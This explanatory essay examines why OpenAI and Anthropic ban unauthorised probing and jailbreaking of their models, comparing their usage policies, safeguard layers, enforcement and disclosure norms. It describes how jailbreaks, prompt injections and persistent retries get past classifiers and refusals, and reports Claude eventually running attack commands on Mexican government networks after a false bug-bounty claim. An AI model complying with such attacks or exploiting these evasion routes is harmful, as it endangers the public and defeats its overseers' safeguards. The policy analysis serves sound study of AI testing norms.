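# Why AI companies forbid unauthorised probing and manipulation of their systems, and where legitimate testing begins

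## What counts as probing or manipulating an AI system

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large language models, offer them through chat apps and programming interfaces, and limit what the models will do for users. Their rules forbid users from bypassing those limits or testing them without permission. Anthropic's rules also forbid sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. But the same companies invite people to attack their systems, because no developer finds every fault alone. Much of what the public knows about these models' weaknesses comes from outsiders who weren't invited to test them.

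Suppose someone gives a model a program's source code and asks it to find a security flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The model declines, but three kinds of people might keep trying. A curious user wonders how firm the refusal is, a criminal wants to break into a company that runs the program, and a safety researcher wants to know whether the refusal would stop the criminal. All three may send identical messages, and the developer can see little else. Claiming to be a researcher helps little, because the criminal can make the same claim.

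Anthropic says in a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 that exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find the holes) are legitimate or harmful depending on who does them and what permission they have from whoever has the right to give it. Because the company cannot yet tell reliably who is asking, it expects to block such requests from everybody. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by proposing that developers judge the technical substance of a request instead of relying on stated intent. They would consider how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and complex the attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. That ought to make refusals more consistent, but it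 also gives our three people the same answer by design, so the developer has to either refuse the researcher or help the criminal.

### What stands between a user and a harmful output

A safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system will do. Anthropic names four kinds for Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in September 2026.

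AI companies restrict access to some models and abilities before a user enters any prompt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at launch went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives customers access to more of its models' security abilities if they supply extra identification and describe their professional use. Such checks are the obvious way to tell researchers from criminals, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

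Developers use safety training to give the model itself a strong tendency to decline dangerous requests, but this doesn't guarantee that it will decline every one. On OpenAI's own set of security-related jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for other layers of protection to catch.

A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the "safety margin". It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request about security has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Explained*, Kumari's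 newspaper guide to the subject, relays Anthropic's report that its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Those are the developer's own figures on a fixed set of prompts, and the classifiers may do worse against real attackers, who adapt their methods.

Monitoring comes last. After a conversation ends, staff and software search stored traffic for patterns of misuse and shut down what they find. To make this possible, Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, a requirement that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits "carries real costs for us with customers".

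The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this combination of safeguards defence in depth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of it, a stack of Swiss cheese in which each slice covers holes in the others. This protection depends on the holes being in different places. If the same way of disguising a request gets past both the model and the classifier protecting it, the two layers give less protection than two independent ones would.

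### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and red teams

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People who roughly agree on that definition still disagree about which cases meet it. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken it and published screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only talked the model past its conversational refusals, as people can with nearly every language model. The company said that the independent classifiers were still working, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only information that was already public. On Anthropic's account, a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help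 with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

That definition is convenient for a developer, who can much more easily claim that nobody has jailbroken its model. A definition that counts every refusal somebody persuades a model to drop is no better, because nearly every model would qualify as jailbroken and the word would not distinguish between them. By the end of the same month, Anthropic itself was using the term more loosely, to cover "minor" jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, "narrow harmful" ones that unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. This usage seems better because the word describes the technique, and the danger can be measured separately.

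A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry about this kind most because an attack usually takes many steps, and a jailbreak that unlocks only one of them leaves the attacker stuck at the next. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. It ran 1,500 attacks, all assembled from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A result of none depends on which attacks were tried as well as on the model's safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's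 How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is more often the victim. Someone else places text in a web page, email or other material the model reads, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The danger grows with the model's access. A chatbot can only write something bad, while an agent with access to a firm's files can leak them. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, includes such attacks in a public tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

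Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others exploit them. In traditional security, the term implied that the team had permission to act as the enemy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI researchers have broadened the term, and uses it for outside testers with or without the developer's consent. Calling work red teaming therefore doesn't show that it was authorised. In this wider sense, the term covers both the government and private teams that spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch and a doctoral student who attacks the public version from her own account without telling anyone. The student may be able to claim good faith, which means that she tests in order to find and correct flaws and does it in a way designed to avoid harm.

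### Probing, escalation and coercion

The rules and customs at issue concern conduct, and the conduct comes in kinds that often occur together but need not.

Probing is sending inputs to learn where a system's safeguards fail. A person can probe without arguing with a refusal, for example by asking one question on each of several hundred subjects and noting which ones the model answers. Escalation is continuing after a refusal with repeated or progressively stronger attempts. People can escalate without any interest in safeguards. Because Fable 5's safety margin is so wide, many people who rephrase and try again must be programmers with innocent tasks. Coercion is using threats, abuse or emotional pressure to make a model comply. Someone who swears at a chatbot out of boredom is being abusive but not coercing it, because they aren't trying to make it do anything.

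All three can hurt the public in the same way, by producing something dangerous or a method for producing it again. Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers. Escalation deserves separate attention because later attempts may succeed where the first failed. Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

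Harm to other users is easier to overlook. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off until 1 July. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. But Anthropic protested on the day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and later said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the technique itself put the public in little additional danger, and the losses fell on the developer and its customers. Some of those losses outlasted the ban, because Anthropic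 trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

One can fairly object to blaming the researchers for all this, since the government chose the remedy and a criminal could still find a flaw that nobody reports. But even apart from that episode, developers respond to successful attacks by tightening safeguards, which then catch more people who meant no harm.

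People who probe a system also take risks, mainly that the company will suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers during good-faith work without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A milder consequence is that the model may refuse more of their requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher whose tests look like attacks may therefore measure stricter behaviour than the public sees, which is bad for the research.

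When threats succeed in getting a dangerous answer from a model, they harm the public just as any other jailbreak does. When they fail, or the answer was harmless anyway, the only others who might be harmed are the person making the threats and the model. Nobody has settled whether a model has interests that abuse could damage, so this part of the norm is the most contested.

### Who sets the norms, and the custom from software security

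Developers set norms by contract. A usage policy defines acceptable uses, and the terms of service make it binding, so the company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. States set norms by law, and the Fable 5 order shows that a state may act against the developer as well as the tester. Security researchers have their own norms about how to test, whom to tell and when to publish, and they enforce them mostly through reputation. These norms are fairly settled for conventional software, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that they are not settled for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differ even on whether to notify a company before publishing.

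The customs for disclosing software flaws grew out of a dispute that is older than software. In the nineteenth century, locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In computing, knowledge of flaws at first passed among a small circle of hackers, engineers and security professionals, some of whom used it to break into systems. In the 1990s, the mailing list Bugtraq made this knowledge available to anyone who subscribed. Rauch, whose company ran the list, took it as given in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that flaws will creep in as software grows more complex. On that view, the practical issue is who learns of the flaws and how soon.

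Advocates of "full disclosure", or publishing everything, argued that underground attackers already knew many of these methods, so publication mainly helped the administrators who had to defend against them. Opponents answered that it armed new attackers, and that using publicity to press a vendor into fixing its product came close to extortion. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of the period, describes how a profession of penetration testers and "ethical hackers" separated itself from the "black hats" who posted on the same list. Some hackers opposed all publication. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes their movement, which held that every exploit on Bugtraq gave unskilled attackers a weapon, and that security companies were profiting from the fear.

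Vendors' behaviour probably did the most to win toleration for uninvited testers. Prince (2010), in *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*, observed that companies tend to respond faster under threat of public scrutiny. Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also advised its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

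Whether the AI field should adopt this custom depends on how closely testing an AI model resembles testing other software. Prince was writing about two incidents that happened within a week of each other. In one, a Google engineer disclosed a flaw in Windows XP, which a researcher can take apart on her own computer without touching anyone else's. In the other, people collected the email addresses of iPad owners by exploiting AT&T's website, a live system that held strangers' data. Testing a commercial AI model resembles the AT&T case in one respect, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the tester needs an account to reach it.

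Another difference is how easily a flaw can be fixed. The old bargain assumed that a vendor could fix what a researcher found, so a report helped defenders more than attackers. Anthropic accepts that argument for software, but says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. A published jailbreak may therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than a published bug. Longpre and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same closed systems. The developer controls who gets an account, and outsiders can't see what the model tells other users, so if they may not test it, the public has little to rely on besides the developer's word.

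## What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic set out most of their limits on testing in their usage policies, which both companies rewrote in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate its usage policy. Anthropic announced its new policy on 8 October and put it into force on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary on the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk. OpenAI published its new policy on 21 October, with effect from 20 November.

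### Anthropic's ban on bypassing guardrails

The main rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", is that users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in the company's products without its prior authorisation. The policy's two examples are getting around the sign-up or login process and instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection.

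Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no clause on jailbreaking, only a general ban on interfering with its products and services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, mentioned jailbreaking and prompt injection, but it banned bypassing restrictions only "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". The current text gives harmful output as just one example of a bypass, so the ban applies whatever the purpose.

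That change affects people with innocent tasks. Suppose a classifier blocks a programmer's request for help with a bug, and she rewords it until it goes through. In 2024 this clause probably wouldn't have applied to her, because she wasn't seeking anything harmful. Now it arguably does, because she bypassed a guardrail on purpose. Anthropic is very unlikely to want to punish her, but the wording no longer protects her.

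Testers need Anthropic's permission before they begin, whereas in ordinary penetration testing the client's consent is usually enough. The policy also applies to the end users of products that contain Claude. If an online shop builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and hires testers to attack it, they need Anthropic's authorisation to try to jailbreak the underlying model. Marks & Clerk warn that a business in this position may be at risk from the behaviour of its own users. The shop could therefore lose its access to Claude if a stranger attacks the chatbot for fun.

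In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic announced a new section on attacking computers and networks. In its current form, the section allows people to use Claude for security research on other systems that they own or have permission to test, including work within a bug bounty, a programme that invites reports of flaws and usually pays for them. This exemption applies only to that section, so it does not lift the ban on jailbreaking Claude, which is in a different one. A further clause forbids using Claude to circumvent the guardrails of other platforms, so someone who asked Claude to help jailbreak a competitor's model would break Anthropic's rules as well as the competitor's. The clause has no exception for cases where the competitor agrees.

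Anthropic does not ban testing merely because it is uninvited. Someone who probes Claude using only ordinary questions is not bypassing anything. The company also asks users to report harmful or biased outputs, by email or with the thumbs-down button.

### OpenAI's ban on uninvited testing

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are much briefer. They prohibit using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" and, in the next list item, "circumventing our safeguards", but they don't define either phrase or give examples. Both phrases were already in the October 2025 version, as a copy kept by the data company Databricks shows.

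The word "unsolicited" implies that people may run tests OpenAI has asked for. The company may also grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. It considers the partner's identity, the intended use, the safeguards that would apply and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI approved. The policy's example concerns national security customers, so it gives safety researchers little indication of whether they could get an exception.

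Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that the 2026 update also banned extracting what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the working that a model produces on its way to an answer and that users don't see. The ban covers extraction "through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards". Asking a model how it reached an answer involves none of these, so a user who asks out of curiosity seems to be safe.

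| Matter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on bypassing safeguards | Yes, whatever the purpose | Yes |
| Ban on uninvited testing that bypasses nothing | No general ban | Yes, if it counts as "safety testing" |
| Ban on extracting hidden reasoning | No separate clause | Yes, by three named routes |
| Exception for authorised work | Prior authorisation from Anthropic | Case-by-case exceptions for particular partners |
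| Appeal | No clause in the usage policy | Yes |

### Whether the ban on testing reaches a journalist

Suppose a journalist opens a ChatGPT account, writes as a depressed fifteen-year-old, and records how the chatbot replies when the character mentions suicide. She is testing the product's safety and nobody at OpenAI asked her to, so the ban, taken literally, covers her.

She could argue that "safety testing" means attacking safeguards, as red teams do, and that she only held a conversation a real teenager might hold. But OpenAI has a separate rule against circumventing safeguards, so on her reading the ban on testing would add almost nothing.

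Her other argument, based on grammar, is clever but not very plausible. The list covers purposes for which people may not use ChatGPT, such as developing weapons, and OpenAI wrote "our safeguards" in one item but left "our" out of the item on testing. She argues that the company may therefore have meant people who use ChatGPT to test somebody else's systems uninvited. But another item already covers breaking into other people's systems, and practitioners would normally call that kind of work security testing. The literal reading looks best, even though OpenAI may never apply it to a journalist.

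That result is uncomfortable because parents need the information such tests produce. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, found that the teenage version of ChatGPT often warned parents late or not at all when minors talked to it about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to a Reuters report relayed in Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. If Common Sense Media did this work without an invitation, the rule gave OpenAI grounds to close the nonprofit's accounts.

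The journalist does better under Anthropic's policy, because recording a reply doesn't bypass a guardrail. But the policy also forbids soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm, so she breaches it if her character asks about them, even though her readers probably most want to know whether the model refuses that question. Anthropic has said that its new rule against cruelty to its models does not prohibit testing and research, but the clause on self-harm has no such exemption.

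### Evaluation "within these boundaries"

One sentence in OpenAI's section on training other models seems to help testers. It permits people to use the company's models for research, software and product development, and "model evaluation and benchmarking", all "within these boundaries". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The sentence doesn't specify which boundaries OpenAI means.

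A researcher could take "these" to mean the limits in the same section, which concern training rival models and extracting hidden reasoning. On that reading, anyone may evaluate an OpenAI model, including its safety, as long as the results don't go into a competing product. The text gives this reading some support, since "these" most naturally refers to what comes just before it. The section also restricts what people may do with outputs from an "evaluation", which suggests that OpenAI expects outsiders to run evaluations.

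OpenAI could reply that the boundaries are those of the whole policy, since users must follow all of it. The sentence would then only mean that the ban on training doesn't stop developers from, say, comparing how well models write code. It would not permit safety tests, which OpenAI restricts elsewhere.

On the researcher's reading, the limits on training are the only ones, so anybody could run a benchmark made up of jailbreaks, like FAR.AI's. That conflicts with OpenAI's unqualified ban on circumventing its safeguards, so OpenAI's reading is probably right, but it leaves a large area unsettled. Comparing models on coding is clearly allowed, and a jailbreak benchmark clearly needs permission. It is less clear whether a safety benchmark needs permission if it asks the model ordinary questions and counts the bad answers. Much useful outside research is of this kind, and OpenAI could settle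 the matter by adding one sentence.

### How the companies enforce the rules

OpenAI describes how it enforces its rules in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence that also lists attempts to circumvent safeguards as prohibited. Classifiers, blocklists and other monitoring tools scan what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag an account or conversation, trained staff read the material in context, together with any pattern over time, because software can miss what a person intended. The staff may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and may also disable the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

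OpenAI also has responses short of a ban. In choosing one, it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and whether the user has broken the rules before, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Income Magazine reports that the company also plans to have ChatGPT end conversations with people who seem persistently preoccupied with violence, and that it may temporarily suspend those who keep returning to the subject. Someone testing how ChatGPT handles violent users would appear to be doing the same thing.

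Under its policy, Anthropic may warn users, throttle their use (slow it down or cap it), or limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic doesn't promise to take these steps in order, so it could terminate an account without sending a warning first.

Anthropic also now requires less evidence before it acts. In 2023 it could act if it "discovered" a violation and in 2024 if it "learned" of one, but now it need only "suspect that you may have violated" the policy. A machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, presents warnings as an addition in the 2026 version, but Anthropic's 2023 policy had already provided for them before they were removed.

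Developers have a decent case for acting on suspicion. A developer that waited for proof before cutting off someone who seemed to be designing a pathogen would act too late. But the same standard applies to a student whose tests merely look odd, and a mistaken suspension could end her project.

Anthropic tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". It more or less had to say this, because Fable 5's classifiers block many innocent requests by design. The words "by itself" mean that a block could still count as evidence alongside other things, such as twenty more blocks in the same hour. Anthropic does not say how many blocks would be suspicious, presumably because an attacker would stay just below that number. For users who run into these blocks, it also runs verification programmes that adjust the safeguards for approved work.

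A user who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can appeal by email or through its support pages. OpenAI says it "may" notify people of its reasons, so some may have to appeal without knowing what they did. It also warns that misusing the complaints process, such as by submitting obviously unfounded notices, may bring further action. Anthropic's usage policy has no appeal clause, though an appeal may be possible by another route. Anthropic also prohibits using a different account to get around a ban.

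### The dispute over hidden reasoning

In July 2026 OpenAI enforced its rules on a large scale against people trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, calls this "adversarial distillation", meaning the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. The attempts began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, and investigators later found a related group of over 15,000 users, according to Infobae. OpenAI suspended or restricted accounts, tightened its registration checks and said it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July.

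OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, were behind the core of the activity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company did not offer hard evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI was unsure whether a single actor ran the whole operation and didn't disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts worked.

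Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but people connected with the company could have attempted extraction without using the results in that model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic accused Moonshot in its own September 2026 report of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. This makes OpenAI's accusation more believable, although Anthropic also competes with Moonshot. Outsiders can't check either account, because only the developers hold the logs.

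The same episode shows that a rule's wording may determine little about how it is enforced. In early July, independent security researchers also extracted hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the flaws to the companies and published a paper in August, after which OpenAI confirmed their findings and linked to the paper in its own post. OpenAI already banned circumventing its safeguards, with no exception for people who report what they find. Unless they had permission, the researchers broke the same rule as the people whose accounts OpenAI closed. The main difference between the two groups seems to be what they did with the results, which the policy doesn't mention.

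Such enforcement has since become routine. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. At 10,000 accounts a week, a 1% error rate would mean 100 mistaken actions. Better safeguards may prevent more copying than account closures do. In OpenAI's own tests with automated attackers, one kind of extraction succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

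### Clauses for the public and clauses for the business

Anthropic's policy includes rules that protect the public, such as the ban on getting a model to help with a bioweapon, and rules that protect the company's revenue, such as the ban on paying with a stolen card. The stolen-card clause is in the same list as the one on jailbreaking. It helps to separate the two kinds of rule, because a tester who breaks one that protects revenue may have wronged the company without putting anybody in danger.

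The bans on training other models are harder to classify. OpenAI forbids using its models or their outputs to make training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The rule covers much more than copying answers. A start-up breaks it by having an OpenAI model grade the replies of a chatbot meant to compete with OpenAI's models, then training the chatbot on those grades. A contractor who prepares the data for someone else also breaks it, even if the contractor never trains a model.

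OpenAI defends its ban on using its outputs to train competing models on safety grounds. A model trained on another's outputs can acquire its abilities without its safeguards, so the copy might assist with a cyberattack that the original would have refused. The danger is real, but the ban is poorly matched to it. If safety were the only aim, the ban would depend on the new model's safeguards rather than on whether it competes with OpenAI's. As written, it covers a rival with strong safeguards but may not cover a dangerous model that replaces nothing OpenAI sells. Anthropic's clause is less open to this objection because it covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. But Anthropic already banned "model scraping" in 2023, when it had no rule against jailbreaking, which suggests that it had commercial concerns early on.

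OpenAI has also tested the value of hiding a model's reasoning. According to OKDiario, the company trained two versions of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw the summaries that ordinary users get. After the first round of training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous abilities, though the results give only modest support for this.

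Rules about resale and intermediaries also serve both purposes. The Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) lists a ban on reselling Claude subscriptions through third-party proxies among the additions of November 2026. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before passing users straight through to its models. These rules protect subscription income and the companies' control over their customers. They also help with enforcement, since a developer can't suspend a person it sees only as part of a reseller's traffic. Some of the July campaign passed through third-party providers.

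The ban on extracting hidden reasoning may be the most frustrating of these rules for safety researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out. The ban applies equally to a competitor who wants the reasoning for training and a researcher who wants to check whether a model reached a harmless answer for a worrying reason.

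## Why uninvited probing and persistence are treated as dangerous

The same clauses apply to safety researchers, competitors and criminals. Developers could try to exempt safety researchers, but there are four arguments against it: a successful test can itself produce something dangerous, other people can copy a method that works, the developer can't tell why someone is testing, and someone who keeps trying will often succeed. All four are true to some degree, but each supports a narrower rule than those the companies have written.

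### A successful probe can produce the harm

In ordinary software security, a researcher can usually prove that a flaw exists without doing any damage. For example, she can make the target computer open its calculator, which shows that she could have run something worse. A language model's safeguards are harder to test this way because their job is to stop the model from producing certain text. The most convincing proof that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent is the explanation itself.

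In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on disclosure, emailed xAI to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He seems to have behaved responsibly, but his test had still produced the guidance, and he could not tell whether anyone at the company had read his warning.

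One can reply that text read only by a careful researcher harms nobody, and that the flaw existed before she found it. She can also reduce the risk by stopping once it's clear that the model would comply, or by asking about a harmless stand-in. Stand-ins have limits, since a classifier trained to recognise nerve agents may ignore a harmless question, and the test would then reveal little about the classifier. But most probes have nothing to do with weapons. When a journalist checks how a chatbot talks to a depressed teenager, the worst result is a bad reply that only the journalist sees. The argument therefore justifies strict control over tests that could yield a weapon or a working cyberattack, but gives very little support to a general ban on uninvited safety testing.

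### A working method can be copied

A jailbreak is a way of wording prompts, so someone who finds one can easily teach it to others. The best evidence that dangerous people do this comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group with two main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that foreign operatives visited their camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions then set up dedicated AI units, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts at between five and 20 people each. ASIS also quotes Juelich as saying that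 similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State.

Some methods also work on several companies' models, so a discovery about one product can endanger another's users. But this transfer is far from complete. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, but would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists.

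But attackers already have plenty of techniques to copy. FAR.AI built its attacks from public ones, some of which it says anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. A researcher who keeps a new discovery to herself adds nothing to that supply. The interviews with former fighters, as HSToday describes them, also don't establish whether the trainers learned their methods from researchers, from criminals or by trial and error. AI Frontiers contends that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, an uninvited tester who reports what she finds may remove more danger than her test created.

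The best answer to this is that private findings don't always stay private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it secret. The attacker appears to have collected bug-bounty reports for information about particular companies they were preparing to attack. A researcher's notes on working jailbreaks would presumably interest the same kind of thief. That is a good reason to make testers store their findings securely and think carefully before publishing, but a weaker reason to stop them from testing.

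### The developer cannot see intent

In February 2026 the Israeli security firm Gambit revealed that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, which is much what an honest tester would have said. Thomson Reuters adds that Claude resisted at first, noted that some instructions looked like attempts to avoid detection, and asked for verification. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that it eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks.

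Anthropic has the same trouble with requests about biology. One of its examples is a grant application, written with Claude, for research on the genes that let smallpox and its relatives disable the immune system. Knowing which genes do this helps anyone who wants to weaken such a virus for a vaccine or to strengthen it. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Knowing what most of them intended would not have revealed the programme's purpose.

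Software that looks for suspicious conduct doesn't solve the problem, partly because attacks are rare. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a developer handles a million conversations, and its detector flags 95% of attacks, 95% of good-faith tests and 0.1% of all other conversations.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 8.6% |
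| Good-faith tests | 10 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 999,890 | about 1,000 | 90.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,104 | 100% |

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent conversations, but nine out of ten people it flags are still innocent. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would shut out about a thousand harmless customers to catch 95 attackers.

Suppose the developer then improves the detector so that it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent conversations. The total falls to about 204 flags, and attacks now make up 46% of them. This helps ordinary users a lot, but it doesn't help the researcher, because flagged attackers still outnumber flagged testers ten to one. The detector responds to what people do, and both groups do the same things, so a flag can't identify a researcher however good the detector becomes. Registration before the test can, because the developer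 then knows which accounts belong to testers.

The obvious objection is that this argument supports letting researchers register, but not punishing those who don't. If a developer can't tell testers from attackers, its only reason to think someone is an attacker rather than a tester is that attackers are more common. Registration also gives the company a say in who examines its product, and it may be slow to approve a critic.

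Registration doesn't reveal motives either. The attacker who collected other people's bug-bounty reports also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted, so he would have had a respectable record. A thief using a registered customer's stolen access key looks exactly like that customer. Still, a false registration takes more work than a false sentence in a prompt, and it gives the developer a name to investigate. Anthropic similarly says that, in biology, the only safe way to offer the most advanced abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

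### Persistence pays

Suppose, again for illustration, that a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts to get past it, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. One person could make that many attempts in an afternoon, and would probably get past a safeguard that stops almost every individual attempt.

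This is why developers act on accounts as well as on single prompts. A company that judges each message separately sees 200 unrelated requests and correctly refuses nearly all of them. If it suspends an account after 20 refused attempts, the attacker has had less than a 10% chance of success by then. But an attacker who opens nine more accounts is back to 200 attempts and a 63% chance of success, so the company also has to recognise when the same person is using several accounts. OpenAI (2025) described an operator who was managing multiple accounts and whom it had linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that they switched accounts when a company blocked one.

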